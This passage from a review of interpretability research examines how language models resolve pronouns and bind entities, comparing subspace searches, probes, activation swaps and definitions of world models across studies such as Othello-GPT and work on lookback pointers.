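The last part of the study examines attention heads. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues had earlier found that language models copy text in two ways, using token heads that repeat exact tokens and concept heads that copy whole words as concepts. Trinley and colleagues suggest that binding and stereotype use the concept heads, which retrieve an occupation together with its pronoun, and that recency uses the token heads. This would explain why the binding and stereotype subspaces overlap.

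They ranked heads by moving their outputs between texts that present the technician and the customer in opposite orders. Then they set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero, one after another, and measured accuracy on 50 other texts:

| Model | Concept heads removed | Accuracy | Token heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 11 | 94% → 16% | 72 | 80% → 44% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 29 | 88% → 30% | 1 | 46% → 90% |
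| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 11 | 100% → 96% | 21 | 48% → 76% |

The concept heads matter a great deal in the OLMo and Qwen models, where removing equally many random heads cost only 7 points. In Llama, removing them did no more damage than removing random heads. Removing the token heads raised accuracy in Qwen and Llama, which the researchers take as a sign that the two routes compete. (The paper gives Llama's gain as 40 points, but its own accuracies differ by 28.)

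They also describe the token route as spread over many heads with small effects. This fits the OLMo model, but not Qwen, where removing a single head nearly doubled the accuracy. The way the token heads were ranked is also puzzling. As the paper describes it, a head ranked high if its output raised the probability of "she", even though the last pronoun in the text that supplied the output was "he". A head that copied the last pronoun would lower that probability. Removing the heads does have real effects, but it isn't clear that these heads copy the last pronoun.

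### How the search compares with probes

An earlier benchmark, *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), compared this kind of search with simpler ways of finding a direction. It used 29 grammatical tasks and the Pythia models, which have 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and are much less capable than today's best models. One task requires a model to continue "John walked because" with "he" and "Jane walked because" with "she". Three others test whether the model chooses "himself" or "themselves".

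Every method had to supply one direction. The researchers then moved the base's activation to the source's position along it and measured the log odds ratio, the same kind of score that Yamakoshi and colleagues used. They took the most effective position in each layer and averaged over the layers. These are the results for "he" and "she" in the largest model:

| Method | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
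| Distributed alignment search | 4.18 | 3.15 |
| Linear probe, better of two settings | 3.58 | 4.08 |
| Difference between the two averages | 1.37 | 1.99 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Swapping the whole activation | 3.81 | 4.20 |

Arora and colleagues measured selectivity with a control task like Hewitt and Liang's. They replaced "he" and "she" with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give", and subtracted the effect on these words from the effect on the pronouns. "Dog" is not a plausible continuation of "John walked because", so a method that can still make the model produce it is creating a connection that the model didn't already have. The search had the largest effect of the methods that use one direction, but the probe was more selective. The three tasks with "himself" and "themselves" gave the same ranking.

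The search has an advantage over a probe because it learns from the model's outputs, while a probe uses only activations. This also lets the search build connections that the model doesn't normally use. The benchmark provides little evidence about finding a referent, though, because "John walked because" mentions only one person, so the model only needs that person's gender to choose the pronoun.

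### Can a search create the effect it reports?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a swap can produce exactly the predicted answer through a route that the model never uses. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x from input to output. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

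The third unit carries x to the output. The first also holds x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, we can swap along the direction that combines the first two units equally, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The difference between the activations is (4, 0, 4), and its part along this direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding this to the base's (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output, even though the swap leaves the third unit unchanged. The swap uses the difference in the first unit to make the second nonzero, which changes the output.

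The researchers then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one in which John gives a drink to Mary. They first searched for a direction that carries the order of the names inside the feedforward network of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task. The hidden layer of that network has 3,072 numbers but its output has only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on anything later.

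| Swap | Fall in the log odds for the right name | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden layer of the feedforward network | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found there | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole hidden layer slightly increased the model's preference for the right name, but swapping one direction within it removed nearly half of that preference. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of this effect. The effect of the direction in the residual stream hardly depended on such a part, and Makelov and colleagues consider that direction faithful to the model's computation.

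Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the same test to the third unit of the copying network, which everyone agrees is the right one. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), because a rise in the third unit can cancel a fall in the second. Removing this part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along that remainder changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct answer. They argue that such parts are a normal consequence of how activations vary with the input, and that "illusion" is the wrong word for them.

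They also object that a search has failed if the direction it finds changes 4.2% of answers, because their own studies routinely report far higher rates, around 85% in one case. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that models often spread a signal over several components, so a component that removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

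The reply shows that removing the disconnected part is not a reliable test by itself. But the GPT-2 result doesn't depend on that test alone, because one direction also had a large effect where the whole layer had none. Researchers can make this comparison for any subspace. For "he" and "she" in *CausalGym*, the subspace found by the search had only a slightly larger effect than the whole activation (4.18 versus 3.81). Averaged over all 29 tasks, its effect was more than twice as large (9.95 versus 4.20), so on many of them the subspace must have done more than transfer what the activation normally contributes. Trinley and colleagues searched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think the problem is less likely, but didn't report this comparison.

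A related objection concerns the transformations a search may learn. Geiger and colleagues use rotations but note that other invertible functions would fit their definition. Sutter and colleagues (2025) argue that without any restriction on the function, almost any network can be matched to almost any hypothesis. In the sentences about Sally and Mary, for example, the verb (v) and the adjective (a) each have a value of +1 or −1 as before, and the product v × a is +1 when "she" is Sally and −1 when she is Mary. A non-linear function could turn the pair (v, a) into (v × a, a), swap the first number, and turn the result back into a verb and an adjective that fit the new referent. The score would be perfect, but the function, not the model, would have computed the referent. A rotation can't multiply v by a, so it can't compute the referent this way.

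### Held-out items, untrained models and rival hypotheses

Even a rotation of an activation with 4,096 numbers has more than eight million adjustable values, so a search can fit its training items without finding a subspace that generalizes. Geiger and colleagues reported their main scores on the training items. Arora and colleagues trained on 400 examples and tested on 100 others. Trinley and colleagues held out a fifth of their items, but these come from the same templates as the training items. A stricter test would hold out whole occupations and sentence patterns.

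Running the search on an untrained network gives a baseline for how well it can score on random structure. When Geiger and colleagues did this, the score stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Arora and colleagues also found effects in an untrained Pythia model. Trinley and colleagues report no such baseline, so we don't know how far above it their scores of 60% to 80% are.

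Rival hypotheses need the same search, with the same number of dimensions and the same training. In the technician example, one rival is that the model copies the first pronoun in the text. This shortcut always gives the right pronoun in RUFF, and none of the three hypotheses covers it. Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that another single mechanism might explain the models' choices as well as their mixture does, though they expect it would be harder to interpret.

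## Testing whether the representation stands for an entity

A subspace that passes all these checks, and that changes the referent of "he" from George to Paul in new sentences when swapped, could still hold several different things. It might hold the name "George", or only the fact that the referent is male. It might hold a position in the text, such as the eleventh word, or an order of mention, such as the second man in the sentence. Or it might hold a label that the model assigned to George when the text introduced him and uses to store what the text says about him. Only such a label would function like the mental stand-in that psychologists describe in human readers.

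### Four swaps for two men

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need a text that mentions two people of the same gender more than once, such as "Paul and George are friends. Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available." If the next line asks whom "he" refers to, the model should answer "George". Researchers can then copy the subspace at the last token of the question from another text that ends with the same question. The table gives the answer that each possibility predicts after the swap:

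| Text that supplies the activation | Gender | Name | Position | Order in the last sentence | Label from the introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and George are friends. Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful. | George | Paul | Paul | Paul | Paul |
| Paul and George are friends. George tried to call Paul but he wasn't successful. | George | George | Paul | Paul | George |
| George and Paul are friends. Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available. | George | George | George | George | Paul |
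| Paul and George are friends from their old school. Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful. | George | Paul | George | Paul | Paul |

No two columns are the same, so the four swaps together distinguish every pair of possibilities. The third text differs from the original only in its introduction, so an answer of "Paul" would suggest a label based on who comes first in the introduction. In the fourth, the extra words move the caller's name to the eleventh position, counting the full stop, which is the position of George's name in the original.

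In this design, the man mentioned first in the last sentence is also the caller, so a subspace that holds the role "caller" would give the same answers as one that holds the order of mention. Rewording the call as "George missed a call from Paul because he wasn't available" reverses the order and keeps the roles. Also, if researchers copy the activation at a layer where the model has already retrieved the answer, every swap will look as if the subspace held a name.

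### Binding labels

The idea that models use such labels comes from work on simple facts about people. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used texts which state, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model adds the same kind of label to a name and to the country that goes with it:

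activation of the k-th name = vector for the name + name label k

activation of the k-th country = vector for the country + country label k

To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose label matches his. Feng and Steinhardt couldn't observe the labels directly, so they estimated the difference between two of them. They subtracted the average activation of many names mentioned first from the average for names mentioned second, and did the same for countries. Adding the difference for names to Alice's activation and subtracting it from Bob's should exchange their labels, so that the model places Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

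They tested this on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters and counted how often it still gave the original answers:

| Labels exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Between the names | 0% | 1% |
| Between the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging both sets of labels restored the original matches, as the hypothesis predicts. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The researchers also changed the positions that the model's attention heads register for each name and country. Exchanging the names' positions had almost no effect, and exchanging the countries' positions had a small effect, so the labels aren't just positions in the text.

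The labels also carried over between tasks. With three people in the text, the model answered 88% of questions correctly when the researchers replaced its labels with ones estimated from the same task. Labels from texts about people's favourite fruits gave 80% and labels from texts about coloured shapes gave 71%, while random vectors gave 31%, about the same as guessing. In a multiple-choice task, however, the model seemed to combine each option with its letter directly, without a separate label.

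These experiments distinguish a label from a name and from a position, but not from order of mention, because the first person mentioned always received the first label.

### Lookback pointers

Later work describes the labels as order numbers and shows how a model follows them to an answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 short stories in which two people each fill a container with a drink. The question asks what one of them believes a container holds. According to their account, the model marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind, and then works in two steps:

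1. At each drink, it stores the order numbers of the person and container that go with it. The question supplies the same numbers, and attention heads match them to find the drink's own order number.
2. Attention heads use the drink's number to find the drink itself and copy the word to the end of the prompt.

The researchers call each step a lookback. The number at the end of the prompt is a pointer, because it indicates where to find the answer without containing it.

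Their main swap distinguishes a pointer from an answer. In one example, the right answer was "coffee" for the original story and "tea" for the story that supplied the activation. They copied the last token's activation into the model's run on the original story, one layer at a time. From about layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the activation already contained the word. Between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", the other drink in the original story, which was wrong for both stories. The activation must have held something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original text. Both effects occurred in nearly all of the 80 pairs of stories, and 20 of the activation's 8,192 dimensions were enough to carry the pointer.

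A pronoun could work the same way. If the model stored a pointer to George at "he", a probe trained to read the name there might fail even though the model could still use the pointer to retrieve the name.

### Mixed ways of retrieving an entity

Both of these accounts come mostly from texts with two or three people. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, extended the lists to 20 entries and found that order alone no longer explains the answers. They swapped in one activation, chosen so that each way of finding an entity would give a different answer. In the original text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The new activation came from a text where Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann.

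| What the copied activation holds | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| The order of the clause, which is second | jam |
| The name in the question, "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to the word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing relevant | tea |

Across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, order affected answers most for people near the beginning or end of the list. For people in the middle, order accounted for only about 20% of answers in the smallest Gemma 2 model, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring clauses, as if the order number were only approximate. In the middle of the list, the models relied more on the name in the question or on a direct pointer to the answer.

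The swap could have produced "pie" whether the activation held a pointer or a copy of the answer. To distinguish the two, the researchers changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, a word that does not appear in the original. The swap then did not produce "cod", as expected if the activation held a pointer with nothing to point to. The same swap one layer later did produce "cod".

A formula that combined all three ways of retrieving an entity matched the smallest Gemma model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95. A formula using order alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every answer the same probability. Trinley and colleagues used the same lenient measure for their mixture of pronoun mechanisms, but the gap between the formulas is much larger here.

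Order works best for the first and last people mentioned in a text. If the only candidates are Paul and George, one is first and the other is last, so an experiment could make it seem that the model uses order alone. Adding several other men before, between and after them would be a fairer test.

### A grid of people and relations

A label for George is of limited use if the model can't distinguish his job from his home town. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied texts that give four facts about each of three people or objects. For example, a text might say where Brad was born, where he lives, which city he loves and which he dislikes. They labelled each city with two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation, and looked for the few directions in activation space that best predicted both.

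The activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model formed a rough grid when plotted along two such directions, with one cell for each combination of person and relation. Qwen3-8B's activations formed a similar grid. To test whether the models use the grid, the researchers moved activations within it. Shifting the relation number by one lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the answer in the next cell. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

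The grid reflects more than word order. When the researchers shuffled the facts about the second and third person but kept their original numbers, directions learned from the shuffled texts still predicted the numbers in the original texts fairly well (an R² of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect). Relations with similar meanings also had similar places in the grid.

### Which of these studies tested pronouns

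Feng and Steinhardt, Prakash and colleagues, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked about entities by name or by an attribute, and none tested a pronoun. Dai and colleagues' texts do contain pronouns. A text may name Brad and then call him "he" before mentioning the city he loves, and that city still has Brad's number in the grid. In the texts about families, the pronoun doesn't always refer to the nearest man. One text mentions Brad's son Jack and then says that "he" learned from Paul, and the researchers labeled Paul as Brad's teacher.

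This is still weak evidence about pronouns. Each text covers one person completely before moving on to the next, so a model could assign the right number to every fact by tracking which person the passage is about. In the main experiments, the researchers changed the numbers for people and relations but never the referent of a "he".

Another test by Dai and colleagues comes closer to coreference. The text says that a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, then that "the person living in Canada" is female. To connect "female" with the CEO, the model has to work out that "the person living in Canada" is the CEO. Dai and colleagues could identify the right person from the activation at "female" or "male" about 95% of the time, whether or not the answer fitted the stereotype. But the published example describes the two people in the same order both times, and if all the texts did this,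 the model could match them by order alone.

### Two entities on one token

Even if a probe can read facts about George at "he", the model may not use that copy of them. Bogdan and Lindsey found such a case in their texts about eight characters, each with one of 15 traits. Their probe had to name the trait of every character described so far, using the activation at a single full stop. It consisted of four linear classifiers, which they call slots, and a set of learned weights for each character that determined how much each slot contributed:

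p = softmax(α₁W₁h + α₂W₂h + α₃W₃h + α₄W₄h)

Here h is the activation, each W is the classifier for one slot, and the α's are the character's weights, which also depend on h. All characters share the same four slots, so the probe can detect if the model encodes "calm" differently for different characters.

The slots specialised without instruction. One read the trait of the character the text was currently describing, and another read the trait of the previous character. The two slots' classifier weights had a correlation of only 0.11, so they read almost unrelated directions. Over all characters and positions, a one-slot probe was right 29.7% of the time, a two-slot probe 47.0%, and a four-slot probe 56.3%.

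The researchers then tested which copy the model uses, with lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." They swapped activations between lists that gave Alice different traits:

| Question | Swap at Alice's own sentence | Swap at the next character's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone in the list tall? | Large effect | Almost none |
| What is the tall character's name? | Large effect | Almost none |
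| Who came after Alice? (names exchanged instead of traits) | Large effect | Clear effect |

Qwen3-32B therefore answered factual questions from Alice's own tokens, although Bob's tokens also contained a copy of the information. It did use this copy to compare neighbours. Editing the copy so that Alice's trait conflicted with Bob's made the model more likely to report a conflict between them.

If pronouns behave in the same way, a probe might read George's job at "he" while the model answers every question about his job from the tokens where the text first mentioned it. Changing the copy at "he" would not change those answers. In ALBERT, too, much of the information that determined the model's choice stayed at the names instead of moving to the blank.

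Bogdan and Lindsey also tried sentences that seem to require two links on one token, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food." A second sentence reversed who did what for "drinks", and the model then had to complete a statement about who prepares or consumes what. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and much larger open-weight models often failed. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, recent frontier models at the time, were right most consistently. Most models did almost perfectly when each fact had its own sentence, so the difficulty came from the shared word.

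The researchers tested only the answers of the two most successful models, not their activations. These models may store two links on one token or spread the links over neighbouring tokens. We can't tell from their success whether they can answer factual questions from the copy that Qwen3-32B doesn't use.

### Who was busy?

If a subspace stands for the referent, changing it should alter both the model's answer to "Who is 'he'?" and what the model then infers about that person. One example is the text "Paul works in Leeds and George works in York. Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available." A reader can infer that George was busy, although this is not stated.

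To change the referent, researchers could use a second text that differs only in that George tries to call Paul, so that "he" is Paul. They would copy the subspace's values from it at "available" and the full stop into the original text, then add a question. They would make no edits at the question or the answer, so the copied values can affect these only through what the model computes afterwards.

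| Question | Before the swap | If the referent changed | If the swap only favours the word "Paul" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was busy? | George | Paul | Paul |
| In which city does the busy man work? | York | Leeds | York |
| Who made the call? | Paul | Paul | Paul |

Asking who was busy isn't enough by itself, because any edit that makes the word "Paul" more likely will pass. The question about the city is harder to pass by accident, because the model has to combine the new referent with a fact from the previous sentence, and the word "Leeds" has no special connection with the edit. A third question, about who made the call, checks whether the swap left the rest of the situation unchanged.

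The model could still connect "he" to Leeds through the name "Paul" rather than through a label for the man. Giving both men the same name and distinguishing them by their jobs would rule this out.

A negative result would be harder to interpret because the model could recompute the referent from the rest of the sentence, as with the daughter and the tutor. Researchers would have to repeat the swap at the other words before concluding that the subspace does not affect later inferences.

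### Early tests of later consequences

Feng and Steinhardt ran a test much like this for their labels. In their text, Elizabeth lives in the capital of France and Ryan in the capital of Scotland. In the question, they added that the person in Paris likes tan and the person in Edinburgh likes rust, then asked which colour Elizabeth likes. After they exchanged the labels, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA should have connected Elizabeth with Scotland, then Edinburgh, then rust. The share of answers that matched the original text fell from 73–79% to 24–28%. Guessing between the two colours would give 50%, so the model mostly followed the new link through both steps.

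The beaker experiment that Andreas described was an earlier test of the same kind, since the model's next instruction has to suit the beakers' contents without stating them. The original paper, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), also studied text-based games with rooms, chests and keys. Its probe of T5 got every fact right for 96.9% of the objects and pairs of objects, compared with 81.8% for a version without a language model. The T5 probe got all the facts at a given moment right only 53.8% of the time.

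For the beakers, the probe used the activations of the words that introduced each beaker, which come before any pouring in the text. Later events can still alter these activations because the part of the model the probe examined processes the text in both directions.

Li and colleagues also tried editing activations in the same way in a similar transformer with random parameters. According to a later review, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), this didn't work, so the edit alone didn't supply the information. The trained model's continuations often fitted the edited state, but not always.

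Othello-GPT gave a cleaner result. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained this small transformer in 2022 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. A probe could read from its activations which player held each square. When the researchers changed a square's owner in the activations, the model's predicted moves shifted to those that were legal on the edited board. A move in Othello is legal only if it traps the opponent's discs, so changing one disc can affect which moves are legal elsewhere. The model had to apply the rules to the edited position to predict those moves.

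### Tracking changes or collecting facts later

If a label collects facts about George, the model may keep a record of him that it updates as it reads. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found little sign of such updating. Their texts list the contents of seven boxes, describe objects being added, removed or moved, and end with a question about what one box contains.

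A linear probe at the end of the prompt predicted with nearly 90% accuracy whether a mentioned object was in the box the question asked about (chance was 50%). Probes for each object's location, regardless of which box the question named, scored below 30% (chance was about 12%). The main results come from CodeLlama, a 13-billion-parameter model, which seemed to gather the relevant statements all at once when it reached the question instead of working through the changes in order.

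Tang and colleagues found that this shortcut suppresses the removed object's name everywhere, not just for the box in question. It could therefore suppress the name where it is the right answer, and the researchers confirmed several failures that the mechanism predicts. For pronouns, this means that a model might answer questions about George correctly without having kept an up-to-date record of him. Researchers who try to edit such a record in the middle of a text may find nothing to edit.

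A probe's accuracy also depends on how much computation the probe itself performs. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) uses stories in which people pick up objects, walk between rooms and put the objects down. If Mary picks up the football and walks to the garden, the football's new location has to be inferred. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B located the objects correctly 42.0% of the time, while a more elaborate decoder scored 98.1%. The decoder predicted where each person was and who held each object, learned how these facts change from sentence to sentence, and then applied the rule that a carried object moves with its carrier.

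The activations therefore contained enough information to reconstruct the objects' locations, but the decoder supplied the rule for doing so. The study didn't change any activations, so it doesn't show whether the model itself ever computes the football's location.

### Computing onward from an edited state

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether a model continues from an edited value. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. One of their two systems is mathematically the same as turning and flipping a square, so part of the state depends on the order of the moves. They changed only this part, in a 16-dimensional subspace of the model's activations, and left the state the model had written in the text unchanged.

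If the edit changes the state, the model should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so in 91% of cases for the system that resembles the square and in 80% for the other system, compared with about 2% after the same kind of edit in unrelated directions. Two other checks ruled out simpler explanations. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move, the model's next state usually changed to match. When they copied in an activation from a text that continued differently, the model mostly followed the current move rather than that text's continuation.

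The same study shows that an edit can produce the right answer without changing the state in this way. A common steering method led to the intended next state in 64.3% of new examples for the second system, but at most 13.4% of the squared length of the change it made to the activation lay in the subspace that held the state. On two ordinary language tasks, edits the size of the typical natural difference between activations did very little, and the steering vectors that worked were 26 and 77 times that length.

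Shih and colleagues trained their models to write down each state, which may have made the representation unusually easy to edit. Ordinary text also lacks exact rules for what follows from a change. But researchers could adapt the check with different moves by using different sentences. After changing the referent of "he" from George to Paul, they could add either "He was at the dentist" or "He was on a plane" and ask where Paul was. A model that computes from the edited referent should give a different answer for each sentence, and an edit that only makes one fixed word more likely can't produce both answers.

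None of these studies ran such a test on a pronoun. Vig and colleagues came closest in their experiment with the nurse and the farmer, where changing attention weights made the model slightly more or less likely to continue with "was screaming". That continuation depends on who "she" is, but they measured only the words right after the pronoun. They didn't ask a later question whose answer required combining the new referent with another fact about that person.

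## Judging a claim that the model has a world model

Suppose researchers ran the missing test. After they changed the referent of "he" from George to Paul, the model answered that the busy man was Paul and that he worked in Leeds. People could accept all the results and still disagree about whether the model has a world model, because they use the term in different ways.

### A definition and its diagram

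Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define a world model in a way that experiments can test. They illustrate the definition with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, a camera turns the room into an image, and a network turns the image into motor commands. The network contains a world model if its activations also represent a simplified version of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan.

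They draw this as a diagram. The top row runs from the input to the activations to the output. The world is below the input, with an arrow pointing up to the input because the world produces it. The modelled state is below the activations, and an arrow for the read-out points down to it. Another arrow runs along the bottom from the world to the modelled state.

There are then two routes from the world to the modelled state. The long one goes up to the input, across to the activations and down through the read-out. The short one goes along the bottom and gives the correct simplified description of the world. The network contains a world model if both routes give the same result for every state of the world w:

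g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

| Symbol | Part | Vacuum cleaner | Pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | The world | The living room | Paul's call to George, and whom the writer means by "he" |
| α | Observation | The camera takes an image | The writer puts the sentence down |
| f₁ | First part of the network | From image to activations | From sentence to activations at one layer |
| g | Read-out | A simple function of the activations | A linear probe |
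| φ | Simplification | Marking the robot's place on a floor plan | A human reader's judgement of who "he" is |
| φ(w) | Modelled state | The place on the plan | "Caller" or "person called" |

In the pronoun case, the world being modelled has to include the writer, because the call alone doesn't determine whom the writer means by "he". Similarly, an older study found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was positive in a network trained on Amazon reviews, and Li and colleagues count the reviewer's feelings as the world that this neuron modelled. So a probe that reads "person called" from the activations finds a model of what the writer meant. A model of the call itself would need a different variable, such as whether George was busy.

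Both g and φ have to be simple, or any network that preserved its input would count as having a world model. For φ, they accept functions that people can understand, such as a quick human judgement. The equation only has to hold approximately, and they set no threshold. If it holds well above chance but far from perfectly, they take that as evidence of a world model that explains part of the network's behaviour.

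The definition requires the network only to represent the current state, not to predict what will happen next. Good answers alone don't meet it. A program could predict every board in noughts and crosses by looking up move sequences in a table, without any model of the game. Similarly, a perfect score on minimal pairs wouldn't be enough to show that a language model has a world model.

For a transformer, the activations in the diagram are those of all tokens at one layer. If researchers examined only the activations at "he", they could miss information carried by other tokens.

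### Learned, emergent and causal models

Some uninteresting cases still satisfy the equation, so Li and colleagues add further conditions.

A world model is "learned" if no equally simple read-out works on the input itself. For a linear probe, this means checking that a linear probe on the input embeddings fails. The four sentences with "frightened" and "feared" suit this check well, because a linear probe can't read the referent from the separate words.

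The condition can exclude impressive results. Other researchers have found linear maps of places in language models' activations, but simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map. Li and colleagues therefore think more work is needed before anyone can call those maps learned.

A world model is "emergent" if no simple read-out recovers it from the network's output. (The term doesn't mean here that it appears suddenly during training.) If the output already contains the state, the network has to compute it to do the task, so finding it in the activations isn't surprising. This is a problem for studies that replace "he" with a blank, because the model's output there is a choice between "Paul" and "George", which is the referent itself. A next-word model that has just read the full sentence is a better case, since the next word need not reveal who "he" was. Researchers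 could check this by training the same kind of probe on the output probabilities as on the activations.

If the model's output names the referent, researchers can easily score an intervention, but the representation is less likely to count as emergent. Follow-on questions reduce this problem because researchers can read or edit the activations before the model has seen any question.

A world model is "causal" if the network's output depends on it. In the strict version, the modelled state determines the output completely. A referent can't do this, since knowing that "he" is George leaves most of the next words open. The weaker version concerns one aspect of the output, such as which candidate the model favours:

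aspect of the output = φ₂(modelled state)

For pronouns, φ₂ might be the rule "if the state is 'person called', favour the second name". On ordinary sentences, this equation can hold even for information that the model doesn't use, just as the thermometer matches the thermostat without controlling the boiler. Li and colleagues therefore suggest intervening to test the equation on activations that no input produces. In the study of reviews, the network wrote negative text when the neuron was fixed at zero and positive text when it was fixed at one.

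A world model can be "local", meaning that it holds only for some situations. This may be the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose model. A result from 58 pairs of Winograd sentences is local in this sense.

Pronoun studies tend to meet only some of these conditions. Sorodoc and colleagues had a read-out but made no edits. Yamakoshi and colleagues made edits without a read-out, so their swaps show where the deciding information is but not what it represents. A subspace search provides both, which is one reason to prefer it, but Trinley and colleagues couldn't separate binding from stereotype.

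### From a pronoun to a situation model

A situation model includes much that a text only implies. In an example from Yamakoshi and colleagues, a reader of "the fish ate the worm" can infer that the fish was hungrier before the meal and that the worm is now dead. Their argument that a language model may build something similar runs as follows:

1. "Successful" and "available" identify the referent only in combination with "tried to call".
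2. The model can't know in advance which of the many facts about phone calls will matter, so it has to bring the relevant ones together as it processes the sentence. This differs from retrieving a stored fact, such as a president's year of birth.
3. If the model does this, information from the cue should pass through other parts of the sentence before it settles the pronoun. When "has" or "have" settles it, no such detour is needed.
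4. In ALBERT, swaps between matched sentences revealed roughly this difference in route.

The researchers acknowledge that without the comparison with grammar, they might only have traced how ALBERT resolves pronouns of any kind. But a difference in route is indirect evidence of what the model represents. The model could be combining "available" with a representation of who called whom, or with the word "call". So the researchers write only that the longer route "may require" a rudimentary situation model, and they raise two doubts of their own.

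Lexical preferences could explain the result without a world model. Sentences that cross two verbs with two adjectives would test this more strictly than the word-vector check did. In "Paul lent money to George because he was generous", "he" refers to Paul, but if "lent money to" becomes "borrowed money from", "he" refers to George. Replacing "generous" with "broke" reverses both answers. A preference based on the verb or the adjective alone gets only two of the four sentences right.

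A model could still get all four right by having learned that lenders tend to be generous and borrowers tend to be broke. This is hard to count against the claim that it has a world model, because a situation model is supposed to supply that sort of knowledge. The remaining question is whether the model applies the knowledge to a representation of who lent to whom, which it could also use to answer who now owes money.

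That leads to their other doubt, that resolving one pronoun may require representing very little of the situation. Nobody can list every property of a situation and how each affects the others, a difficulty known as the frame problem, so any reader, human or machine, has to limit itself to working out what the task requires. For a pronoun with two candidate referents, this could be a single variable with two values.

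Such a variable could meet every condition that Li and colleagues set and still contain very little information. A choice between two candidates is one bit, whereas an Othello board, with 64 squares that can each be black, white or empty, takes up to about 101 bits. Both could count as world models, so reporting what the model represents is more informative than reporting that it has a world model.

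### Could rules of thumb explain the evidence?

*LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (Mitchell, 2025) sets a stricter standard. A world model should capture something causal and abstract about the world instead of a large set of statistical associations. It should also be relevant to the system's tasks and easy for the system to use.

Mitchell tests this against Othello-GPT. The original evidence was unconvincing because it relied on non-linear probes, which might have computed the board state themselves. Neel Nanda and colleagues then relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, and linear probes read the board with 99.5% accuracy. Mitchell and collaborators tried to disprove this result and failed. Changing the board state represented in the activations also changed the predicted moves, which met the causal part of the definition.

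It is less clear whether the representation is abstract. In 2024, a group of student researchers reported that the network seemed to compute the board from many narrow rules. One neuron responded when a disc had just landed on A4 and both B4 and C4 were occupied, and helped to mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". Some rules were unreliable and some contradicted each other, but together they were nearly always right. A network like this couldn't easily adapt to a board with ten squares on each side. Mitchell concluded that there was still no strong evidence that language models have abstract world models, and guessed that people also mix such models with heuristics.

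This conflicts with Li and colleagues' view less than it seems to. They define a world model by what information the activations hold and how the network uses it, not by how the network computed it. They say that Othello-GPT can therefore have a world model and also rely on brittle heuristics.

A model might resolve "he" to George by adding up a weak preference for subjects, a link between "available" and people who receive calls, and fifty other rules. If it then stored the result in one place and used it for everything that followed, it would represent the referent, even though a bag of heuristics had produced that representation. Probes and swaps at that place wouldn't reveal how the model had computed the referent.

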